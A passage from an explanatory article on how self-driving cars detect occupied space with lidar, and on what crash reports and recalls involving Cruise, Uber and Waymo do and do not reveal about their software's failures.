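Designers can reduce a car's dependence on labels by having it check whether the space ahead is occupied, whatever is occupying it. Lidar makes this fairly direct. If a laser pulse takes time t to return, it has bounced off something at a distance of

distance = ct/2

where c is the speed of light. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 meters away. The software can combine the distance with the direction of the pulse and mark that point as occupied. If the planned path runs through it, the car can brake or steer around it.

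The Cruise taxi had a check of this kind. It was no longer tracking the woman accurately, but it began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before it hit her because it had detected occupied space ahead. The check worked without a reliable label, but the taxi slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. It would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid her.

A detector that doesn't rely on classifying objects also needs to track their movement to predict which space they will occupy next, and to keep tracking them when their labels change. Uber's software could detect an object without identifying it, by labeling it "other", but it then assumed that the object would not move.

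Some obstacles may be hard to detect at all. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, including 16 between December 2022 and December 2024. A thin chain reflects little of a laser pulse, which could explain some of these collisions. But Waymo attributed them to how its software detected the barriers or responded to them, so they are not clear evidence that detection failed.

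Some empty spaces are also the wrong place to drive. The gaps between the cones on the freeway were wide enough for a car, and the lane beside a stopped school bus may be clear. To stay out of such places, the software has to recognize what the cones or the bus mean.

A car that brakes for every occupied space will brake for things it could safely drive over, such as a plastic bag. Systems that reject unfamiliar inputs usually have this drawback, and on a road a sudden stop can be dangerous. In the NPR report that KQED republished, Ziwen Wan, who has studied driverless cars using open-source data, said that excessive caution can make a car stop abruptly or swerve around ordinary objects. Braking for every occupied space would also let the protesters stop a car with almost any object.

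### What the records leave out

Waymo linked 12 citations to the school bus fault. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Good Morning America reported that cameras on the buses had recorded these cases. A district without bus cameras might have reported none, even if the cars had behaved the same way.

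Neither number is a failure rate. The 19 failures in Austin would be a rate of 1.9% if the cars had met 1,000 stopped buses, but 0.019% if they had met 100,000. It is also hard to tell from the records whether the update worked. Five of the 19 cases came after Waymo's November 5 letter reassuring the district about software updates, but Waymo did not finish installing the update until November 17.

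Regulators often have little more evidence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians based on two crash reports and two public reports. 404 Media quotes the agency acknowledging that the total number of relevant incidents was unknown.

Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that the fault in its cars could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5. The single collision that occurred is compatible with the upper end of this range, but one event is far too few to check the estimate.

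It is also hard to tell from the records why a network gave a particular label. The NTSB published the labels that Uber's software gave the woman in Tempe, but not the scores of the other labels, so "bicycle" may have scored slightly higher than "pedestrian" or much higher. Someone with the software and the recorded sensor data could, for example, remove the bicycle from the data and check whether the software then labeled her a pedestrian.
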